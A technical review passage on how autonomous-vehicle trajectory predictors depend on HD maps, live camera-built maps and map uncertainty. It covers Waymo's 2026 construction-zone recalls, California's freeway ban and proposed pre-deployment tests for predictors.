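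On an empty road, a model has no neighbours' tracks from which to infer the road. Even on a busy road, each track shows only the stretch that the neighbour has just driven. A car 25 metres ahead, moving at 10 metres per second, leaves a two-second track from 5 to 25 metres ahead, and the road beyond it remains unknown. A parked car leaves no track at all. Neither map-free paper reports errors by number of neighbours. The closest evidence is the AgentFormer comparison, in which the map helped more in scenes with one agent than in scenes with four to eight.

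### Using the map only in training

In MFTP's distillation, the map-free network (the *student*) imitates the full network (the *teacher*) both after the encoder, where each vector stands for a possible future path, and just before the decoder turns those vectors into positions.

A student network that learns from a map-based teacher can learn only what can be inferred from the tracks. If two junctions have identical traffic, but one has a side street on the right and the other has a wall, the teacher's vectors differ because its maps differ. The student receives the same input in both cases, so the best it can do is produce a vector between the two. Distillation can therefore teach a network to detect that a queue curves to the right, but not to detect a turn that leaves no trace in the tracks.

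The measured gains from distillation are modest. It lowered MFTP's minFDE by 3 centimetres on the validation set and 5 on the test set, and a separate distillation method lowered map-free HiVT's minFDE by 4 and 7 centimetres, respectively. The network's design mattered at least as much. On the test set, MFTP without distillation had an error of 1.43 metres, compared with 1.47 metres for HiVT with distillation. Schmidt and colleagues found that distillation also helped when the student had a navigation map.

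A simpler method puts the map into the training loss. Chao, Haß and colleagues (2026), in *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections*, trained a small recurrent network on about 90 minutes of traffic at one junction in Munich. To the usual error, they added the average distance from each predicted point to the nearest lane centre:

$$L_{\text{lane}} = \frac{1}{NP}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{P}\min_{k}\lVert \hat{p}_{n,t} - c_k\rVert$$

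Here $\hat{p}_{n,t}$ is the predicted position of agent $n$ at step $t$, $c_k$ is a point on a lane centreline, $N$ is the number of training samples and $P$ is the number of predicted steps. The loss works only if both positions use the same coordinates. The network predicts positions relative to the agent's last known point, and these are rarely more than 70 metres from zero, while the lane centres were about 1,000 metres from the map's origin. Without a correction for this offset, the loss was about 1,050 metres whatever the network predicted, so the network learned nothing from it. With the correction, the average error at two seconds fell from 0.97 to 0.81 metres, according to the paper's text.

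Chao and colleagues trained separate models for horizons from one to five seconds. Adding both the lane loss and a collision loss lowered the average error by 0.18 metres (19 percent) at two seconds and by 0.57 metres (20 percent) at five, from 2.84 to 2.27. The reduction in metres grows with the horizon, as one would expect from a map, but the percentage reduction is nearly constant.

These results are weak evidence for map-free prediction. The network's inputs include the nearest lane's identity, distance and direction, so it uses the map when it predicts, although the paper describes the map only as a training aid. The training and test agents come from the same junction, so the network could learn that junction's lanes. The paper's table for the two-second horizon also contradicts its text. The table lists errors of 0.55 metres without the extra losses, 0.72 with the lane loss and 0.94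 with both, which would mean the losses made the forecasts worse.

### Drawing the lanes from cameras

In online mapping, a network combines images from cameras around the vehicle into one top-down grid of features. A second network then outputs lane dividers, road edges and crossings, each as a chain of points with a type and a confidence score. Researchers can feed these chains into an existing predictor in place of lanes from a stored map.

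A predictor that relies more heavily on lanes needs a better live map. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, tested HiVT and DenseTNT with several mappers on nuScenes, using three-second forecasts. With MapTRv2, HiVT had a minFDE of 0.84 metres and DenseTNT 2.57 metres. A version of MapTRv2 that also outputs lane centrelines cut HiVT's error by 6.5 percent and DenseTNT's by 43 percent. DenseTNT builds its forecasts from the map, so it gains much more from a better map and loses more when the mapper makes a mistake.

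In *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024), the mapper gives the predictor each map point's position and a spread for each coordinate, to help the predictor cope with errors in the live map. In one example, HiVT without the spreads predicted paths that overshot the true path and hit the road boundary.

Zhang and colleagues found that the uncertainty information doesn't always help. It lowered HiVT's minFDE with all four mappers, by 1.5 to 5.6 percent, but raised DenseTNT's with three of them and left it unchanged with the fourth. They also sorted scenes by how much the autonomous vehicle's turning differed between the past two seconds and the next two. In the 52 percent of scenes where its turning hardly changed, the uncertainty information made HiVT's forecasts worse, by only 4 millimetres in final error. It improved the forecasts in the other scenes,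 such as a straight road leading into a bend. One would expect map quality to matter in these scenes, because the vehicle's history no longer indicates its path.

Their remedy is to run the predictor twice, with and without the uncertainty, and combine the two forecasts with a small network. The network's average weight on the forecast without uncertainty was 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 elsewhere. They also let the errors in a point's two coordinates be correlated, since a road edge's position can be known accurately across the road but not along it. Together, these changes cut HiVT's minFDE with the MapTR mapper from 0.84 to 0.74 metres.

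The paper's headline improvement of 23.6 percent is the reduction in DenseTNT's miss rate from its level under the earlier uncertainty method, which had made that rate worse. Compared with DenseTNT using no uncertainty, the miss rate fell by only 7.5 percent and the final error by less than 1 percent.

### Live maps in 2026

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, estimate map uncertainty by comparing two output branches that read image features from different depths of the network. Each branch predicts where a line is and what type it is, and the map is treated as less certain the more their predictions differ. They report that this lowered HiVT's minFDE by 10 percent and its miss rate by 22 percent with the mapper that draws centrelines. However, two branches trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and the method would then assign high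 certainty to a wrong lane.

Gogoi and colleagues estimate how errors are linked along a whole line. If a badly calibrated camera shifts one point of a lane to the left, it probably shifts the neighbouring points too. A model that treats each point separately can't represent this, and lanes sampled from it look jagged. For a line with 100 coordinates, the full table of links would have 10,000 entries, and training a network to predict it directly proved unstable. Gogoi and colleagues therefore approximate it as

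$$\Sigma = D + \kappa L L^\top$$

where $D$ contains the independent error of each coordinate, $L$ is a narrow matrix with 24 columns that captures shared errors such as a sideways shift, and $\kappa$ is a number that rises from zero during training. This needs about 2,500 entries. HiVT then receives 52 numbers for each lane point: its position, the two independent errors and 48 numbers from $L$. The mapper's confidence in the whole line scales and shifts the resulting vector, so training can reduce the influence of doubtful lanes.

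The table gives HiVT's errors on nuScenes with the centreline mapper.

| Map given to HiVT | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live map, no uncertainty | 0.379 m | 0.782 m | 8.5% |
| Live map, separate error for each coordinate | 0.366 m | 0.739 m | 7.6% |
| Live map, linked errors and confidence | 0.342 m | 0.665 m | 5.6% |
| HD map | 0.336 m | 0.653 m | 5.4% |

With the best live map, the final prediction error is within 2 percent of the error with the HD map. Without uncertainty estimates, the error with the live map was 13 centimetres larger than with the HD map, and the new method removed 90 percent of that difference. Modelling map errors as linked accounts for only part of the gain. With another mapper, about 38 percent of the total improvement over modelling errors as separate came from changing only how HiVT received the confidence score.

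*SIPTraj* and similar models show an alternative to passing lines to the predictor. With the MapTR mapper, giving HiVT the camera features directly lowered its final error from 0.84 to 0.74 metres, about as much as the method of Zhang and colleagues did.

The comparison behind the 2 percent figure doesn't include HiVT without a map, so it doesn't show how much a map of any kind helps HiVT in these scenes. If predicting three seconds of nuScenes driving requires little map information, even a poor map will give results close to those of a perfect one.

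The usual nuScenes training and test scenes also overlap geographically, so a mapper can partly memorise the streets it will be tested on (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026, *D2HDMap*). The standard measure for mappers is *mAP* (mean average precision), which here scores out of 100 how many lines the mapper finds within 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres of the true ones. Gogoi and colleagues report 44.9 for MapTR and 55.4 for MapTRv2, and describe no geographic separation. On a split that separates the areas, Shon and colleagues list 22.1 and 29.9. Training details may account for part of the difference, but a fall of about half suggests that live maps would be much worse on new streets, where a vehicle has no stored map. How much this would harm the forecasts is unknown.

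### Mappers that copy a stored map

A vehicle can also give its mapper an old stored map as a starting point and use the cameras to correct it, but the mapper may learn to copy the map instead. Shon and colleagues tested for this on the separated nuScenes areas by withholding the stored map from mappers that had trained with one. The mappers were Uni-PrevPredMap, an older design whose developers had tried to avoid this dependence, and Shon and colleagues' own D2HDMap, which receives only *drivelines* from the stored map. Drivelines show the path a vehicle takes along each lane and aren't visible on the road.

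| Stored data available in training | mAP with it | mAP without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lane dividers, crossings and road edges (older design) | 80.7 | 38.4 |
| The same, plus drivelines | 87.6 | 39.1 |
| Drivelines only (D2HDMap) | 44.8 | 37.8 |

Shon and colleagues attribute the older design's drop in performance to shortcut learning. The stored map contains the same lines that the mapper must output, so copying them works better in training than inferring them from the images. With drivelines, the mapper still has to find the visible markings itself.

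But the last column shows that copying didn't leave the older design any worse at mapping from cameras. Without stored data, all three versions are within 1.3 points of one another. The fall from 80.7 is large mainly because the starting score was inflated. On Argoverse 2, the older design still did slightly better than D2HDMap when both lost their stored data, at 58.4 against 55.5. (The text of the paper gives much smaller losses for that dataset than its table does.)

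Copying is most dangerous when the stored map is wrong, and this experiment included no changed roads. If a mapper copied an outdated lane, the predictor would receive it as part of a live map, and the cameras could appear to have confirmed the lane even though it came only from the old map.

Shon and colleagues tested misplaced drivelines by adding random errors to the vehicle's estimated position and heading. With typical errors of 2 metres and 5 degrees, D2HDMap's score fell from 44.8 to 25.4, well below the 37.8 it reached with no stored data. Training with such errors raised the score to 32.3, still below the score with no stored data. The position error also misplaces the mapper's own earlier output, which it reuses from frame to frame, and this causes some of the loss.

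### The argument for keeping lanes

Defenders of stored maps reply that lane connections rule out paths that a short history of tracks can't rule out. Xiong and colleagues accept this as the reason the best map-based models still beat theirs. The strictest case is the example of the side street and the wall, where the two scenes have identical tracks. Any model that receives only tracks must make the same forecast in both, and better networks or more data can't remove the resulting error.

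The argument is weaker against live maps, because cameras can detect the side street. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (Wan, Keen and Vinel, 2026) cites a study in which curated HD maps consistently gave better predictions than either live maps or no map. Gogoi and colleagues found a 2 percent gap, so the difference can be small for short forecasts, at least on streets like those in training.

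Stored lanes can also compensate for other missing inputs, such as agent tracks. When tracks are lost, *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches unlabelled past detections to an HD map, which gave an 11 percent lower final error than a fine-tuned QCNet that also had no tracks.

The clearest remaining advantage of a stored map is its range. D2HDMap's main tests cover an area of 60 by 30 metres. If the vehicle is at the centre, the live map ends 30 metres ahead, and a car driving away at 50 km/h from just in front of the vehicle leaves the mapped area in a little over two seconds. Longer-range sensors would extend the area but couldn't see behind a building or a lorry. For an eight-second forecast, much of the relevant road may be out of sight when the prediction is made. A stored map covers that part too, where it is correct.

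## What the evidence means for driving on unmapped and altered roads

A forecast error affects traffic only if it changes how the vehicle drives. A three-metre error in the forecast for a car on a parallel street does not change the vehicle's plan, but a one-metre error can be too large for a car that is about to merge.

### From a wrong forecast to a wrong manoeuvre

Planning software commonly works by comparing options. Several times a second, a simple planner draws up candidate trajectories for the vehicle, such as keeping its speed or braking gently, and gives each one a cost:

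$$J(\tau) = C(\tau) + \lambda \sum_j p_j\, c(\tau, \hat{y}_j)$$

Here $\tau$ is a candidate trajectory and $C(\tau)$ measures its delay and discomfort. The predictor supplies the paths $\hat{y}_j$ and their probabilities $p_j$. The term $c$ is 1 if the candidate would collide with path $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a collision counts. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest total, the vehicle starts to follow it, and the cycle repeats.

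Suppose an autonomous vehicle is driving at 20 metres per second in the left lane of a two-lane road. Another car is 40 metres ahead in the right lane, travelling at 10 metres per second. Workers have closed the right lane, and a line of cones starting 10 metres ahead of that car shifts traffic 3.5 metres left, into the autonomous vehicle's lane. The stored map still shows two open lanes.

| Time | True position of the car | Forecast along the old lane | Error |
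|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (20, 1.75) | (20, 0) | 1.75 m |
| 3 s | (30, 3.5) | (30, 0) | 3.5 m |

The final error is well over the 2-metre threshold, so the case counts as a miss. Predicting six paths wouldn't help if they differed only in speed, since each would still end at least 3.5 metres to the side of the vehicle's actual path. The off-road rate would still be zero, because the forecast runs through the cones in a lane that the stored map marks as drivable.

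With this forecast, the planner treats the lane as free and keeps its speed. It can correct itself in every cycle, and even a poor predictor should detect the car's sideways movement once it is visible, but until then the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. To avoid a collision, the vehicle has to lose 10 metres per second of speed relative to the car before the gap closes, which takes a deceleration of $10^2 / 2d$ for a gap of $d$ metres.

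| Vehicle starts braking at | Remaining gap | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 1.25 m/s² |
| 2 s | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3 s | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

The first row is a gentle slowdown that passengers would barely notice. The last is impossible on an ordinary road, where tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.7 limit braking to about 6.9 metres per second squared. So the harm from the stale map is mostly lost time, and a useful measure of a predictor at roadworks would be how soon its forecast leaves the old lane. A real vehicle may also detect the cones directly and treat the right lane as closed, whatever the predictor outputs.

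Best-of-six scoring ignores the probabilities a model gives its predicted paths, but these can determine whether the planner brakes. Suppose one of the six paths cuts left, braking early has a penalty of 2, and a collision has a penalty of 100. If the model gives the cutting path a probability of 0.1, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 10, so the planner brakes. At a probability of 0.01, the expected penalty is 1, so the planner keeps its speed. The minFDE is close to zero in both cases.

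### Ignoring the van that swerves

Suppose an autonomous vehicle on a correctly mapped road is following a car at 15 metres per second, 15 metres behind it. Further ahead, a van in the next lane swerves around a fallen ladder into the car's path. The car's driver takes a second to react, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

For that second the car's history is steady and the lane runs straight on, so only the van indicates that the car is about to brake. A predictor that ignores neighbours puts the car 45 metres further on after three seconds, but the car will have covered only 37. If the autonomous vehicle kept its speed for all three seconds, the gap would be down to 7 metres and closing at 8 metres per second. The car's braking soon shows up in its history, so the planner will react before that, but without the extra second of warning from the van, during which the autonomous vehicle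 travels 15 metres.

A model with this fault could have excellent average scores, because no van swerves in most recorded scenes. It could also do well on every map test, because the map is correct.

Both faults matter at roadworks. When several cars in a row move left at the same spot, they are reacting to something, and the stored lane is no longer a good guide to where the next car will go. A predictor that used those cars' movements could stop relying on the stored lane before the target agent changed course, whereas one that ignores them has to wait for the target agent's own history to change, as the planner in the bottom rows of the table does.

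### Roads with no map at all

An unmapped road is in one respect the easier case, because the vehicle knows that the map is missing and can slow down.

The forecast horizon roughly determines how much a vehicle should slow down. A vehicle that brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, needs $v/3$ seconds to stop from speed $v$. The map-free networks that came close to their map-based versions did so on three-second forecasts, which is long enough to stop from 9 metres per second, or about 32 km/h. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes almost seven seconds, and the evidence for map-free prediction that far ahead is much thinner. Live mapping has a similar limit. If it covers 30 metres ahead, the vehicle can stop within the mapped stretch from about 13 metres per second, ignoring reaction time.

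So the research gives some support to driving unmapped streets slowly. It gives very little to driving an unmapped highway at full speed.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Altered roads caused problems in 2026 for Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis and published the Waymo Open Motion data. Waymo describes the first group of incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

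The recall covers all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which a vehicle passed ramp-closure signs and drove into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. Then, on 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, said his car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (ABC7, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026).

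Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. In its description of the defect, it attributed the problem to the vehicles "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the construction zone.

Waymo's recall is not evidence that predictors rely too much on maps. Waymo blames neither motion prediction nor the map. Failing to recognise a construction zone is a fault of perception or scene understanding, and ranking hazards wrongly is a fault of planning. The "other freeway hazards" may have been other cars, and a bad forecast for one of them could have made a closed lane look like the safer choice, but nothing in the filing supports this guess.

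The filing is evidence about altered roads. The Phoenix closures were scheduled, so somebody knew about them before the vehicles arrived, and the failure was partly that this information didn't reach the vehicles. The events also came in clusters, five on one day and seven on another. One would expect this of a fleet running the same software, since if one vehicle mishandles a road layout, the next is likely to do the same. Human drivers have different habits, so their mistakes at a badly marked closure are less uniform. The filing gives no mileage and no count of closures that the vehicles handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

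As a remedy, Waymo updated its software to recognise freeway construction zones better, rank them higher against other hazards, and slow down when the vehicle may already be in one. The new software also improves the response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and made remote assistance more available to vehicles that have entered one. The update began on 16 June and had reached every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Freeway operations started to resume on 25 June, but paying riders had to wait until 29 July, when service returned first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

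### After the remedy

The fix did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the new recall documents, which list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says that none of them caused a collision or an injury. The recall covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, and by the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

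Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), and three vehicles drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. However, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates an incident with three vehicles on US Route 101 near Burlingame to 5 November, the day before the update. If this is the incident in the recall documents, one of the dates is wrong, and the incident is evidence against the update only if it happened afterwards.

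Potter also describes an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where California Highway Patrol cars were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. A Waymo vehicle tried to pass them, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. According to Rivers, the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder. A map would not have helped, because the signal to slow down came from the patrol cars' behaviour, and the vehicle treated them as slow traffic to get around.

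An earlier recall involved a somewhat similar problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. None of the usual forecasting scores would have revealed the problem, because the bus's path was never in doubt.

The recall over flooded roads shows that a vehicle can detect a change in the road and still respond badly to it. On 20 April an unoccupied Waymo vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo describes an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from roads likely to flood. A stored map is a convenient place to record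 where vehicles should not go, provided that someone knows about the hazard and updates the map in time.

### How operators keep up with changing roads

Waymo (2020) said that its vehicles compare live sensor data with the onboard map, and that a vehicle can identify a change and take another route. Waymo also uses the traffic behaviour it observes on mapping drives to train and evaluate its forecasts. While mapping the Fashion District of Los Angeles, its staff came across hundreds of mannequins outside the shops, which software could mistake for pedestrians waiting to cross. On its help pages, Waymo tells riders that the maps hold fixed features such as road profiles and traffic lights, and that a car may change its route when it meets something unexpected.

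Waymo (2023) added that its software learns from events across the fleet, giving a construction zone as an example. In principle, the first vehicle to meet a closure could warn the others, but only if it recognises that the road has changed. Failure to recognise construction zones is one of the two faults that Waymo reported to NHTSA. If none of the seven vehicles recognised the closure on 18 May, there was no warning to pass on. Waymo gives no times for the seven entries, so they may also have been too close together for a warning to help.

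In *Navigating Construction*, the truck operator Kodiak argues against heavy dependence on maps. It points out that most self-driving systems use highly detailed maps to work out where they are, and that those maps stop being accurate when a construction zone appears. A map error can therefore harm a forecast through both wrong lanes and a wrong estimate of the vehicle's own position. Kodiak adds that a stuck robotaxi is relatively easy to rescue, and that its operator can send later vehicles another way. That is fair for a vehicle that stops when it cannot interpret the road, but the vehicles in the recall filings kept driving.

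Tesla and the British company Wayve promote driving systems that need no HD map. Such a system has no stored lane geometry to go out of date, which removes at least the most obvious source of the fault in the cone example. Its network may still have learned that cars go straight on where the road has always gone straight, and it has to recognise cones. It also needs directions, and in Phoenix, where the trouble began with closed ramps, a navigation map that didn't include the closures would have sent a car without an HD map up the same ramps. Whether the car then stopped would depend on how well it read the signs.

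### What regulators require

Federal oversight of these failures in the United States has worked mainly through recalls, which come after the failures. The manufacturer reports a defect, describes a remedy and then reports on progress. In its letter acknowledging the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminds Waymo that it must send eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. In its letter on the flooded roads, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA requires an amended report because Waymo had not yet described a final remedy. Neither letter sets a test that the new software must pass.

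California has more direct control, because a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or run driverless vehicles there. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from all the state's freeways, calling its operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), to have the ban lifted Waymo must show the DMV that its cars notice and safely handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar situations within their operational design domain (the conditions in which they are supposed to be able to drive). After the ban, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Its service on surface streets continued, at more than half a million trips a week.

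These conditions concern the vehicle's behaviour and let Waymo choose how to meet them. It could try fresher maps, better cone detection, a different ranking of hazards or a better predictor. That flexibility seems sensible because people outside the company know little about which part failed. The conditions also leave open what would count as evidence that Waymo has met them, and the DMV has given no timetable.

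The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a new rule that amounts to a compulsory map change. Autonomous vehicles may not enter an area that the authorities have closed to them during a public safety incident, and any vehicle already inside must leave. To comply, an operator must be able to send closures to all its vehicles quickly. Operators could send out planned roadworks the same way if road agencies published them in a usable form. The new rules also include stricter safety criteria for permits, standards for remote staff and broader data reporting.

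### Tests worth running before deployment

The research supports four kinds of test for a predictor, and each covers a different failure.

The first test is to remove the map. Developers should report errors both for the deployed model with its map withheld and for a version retrained without one, because the two results can differ by a factor of ten. A good result for the retrained version supports using it as a fallback on unmapped roads, at the prediction horizons and in the kinds of places tested. It does not show how the model handles wrong maps. A missing map is easy to detect, but an outdated one looks like any other map in the network's input.

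The second test therefore reverses scene attack, keeping the recorded tracks and changing the map so that it is wrong. A reasonable standard would be that a wrong map never makes a forecast worse than having no map. In the roadworks example, the forecast along the old lane would fail this standard, because even simply extending the car's latest motion would give a path that starts to leave that lane at two seconds. Developers should also record how long the forecast takes to leave the old lane after the traffic does, since that delay determines how hard the vehicle must brake.

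Running the same altered scenes with and without other cars ahead would show whether the model uses those cars to override the map. Developers should also run the ordinary scene attack test, because a model could pass the first test by ignoring its map.

Passing both tests doesn't show that a predictor will work at real roadworks. Editing a map doesn't add cones, workers or temporary signs to the scene, and the drivers in the recording were following an ordinary road. People approaching a real closure hesitate, merge late and brake for each other. Detectors of map changes did clearly worse on real changes than on artificial ones, and predictors may well do the same. Recordings of real closures, paired with the maps the vehicles carried at the time, would be much better evidence, and operators with large fleets must have thousands of them.

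The third test is to remove neighbouring agents from the scene. The forecast should change when the removed agent is one that people marked as influential, and hardly change when it is a bystander. A model that fails the first part may ignore the swerving van, and one that fails the second reacts to agents that don't matter. Passing shows only that the model is sensitive to the right agents, and it might still respond to the van wrongly, for example by predicting that the car behind it will speed up. The forecast error with the van present therefore also has to be low, measured in scenes where the van did determine what happened. Human labels of influence are also scarce.

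The fourth is to report errors separately for scenes with much interaction and scenes with little, so that good results on many easy scenes don't obscure failures on a few hard ones. People, or a predictor other than the one being tested, should sort the scenes.

A small group of scenes gives only a loose upper bound on a model's failure rate. If a model handles $n$ independent scenes without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. A model with no failures in 300 interactive scenes could still have a failure rate of about 1 percent.

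If forecasts failed on one in a hundred altered roads, a large fleet would make many bad forecasts. If Waymo's half a million weekly trips average 8 kilometres, its fleet drives 4 million kilometres a week. At Lambert and Hays's estimate of one permanently changed map square per 540 kilometres, it would encounter about 7,400 changed squares a week. A failure rate of one in a hundred would then produce 74 bad forecasts a week, and a rate of one in ten thousand would produce fewer than one. The real number of encounters should be smaller because an operator corrects its map after the first few vehicles pass, although the estimate also leaves out temporary roadworks. Most bad forecasts would do no harm. Still, showing that the failure rate is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 scenes without a failure, far more altered roads than any public dataset contains.

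None of the four tests covers the rest of the vehicle. If Waymo's description of its defect is right, a perfect predictor would not have kept those vehicles out of the construction zones, since the software either didn't recognise the zones or ranked them below other hazards. Catching such faults takes trials of the complete system on closed lanes, first in simulation and on test tracks, then on real freeways with a trained person at the wheel, as Waymo was doing in November according to Potter. Operators would also have to repeat these trials after every significant software update. Waymo's June update was a recall remedy for this fault, yet its vehicles were driving in closed lanes again by the autumn.
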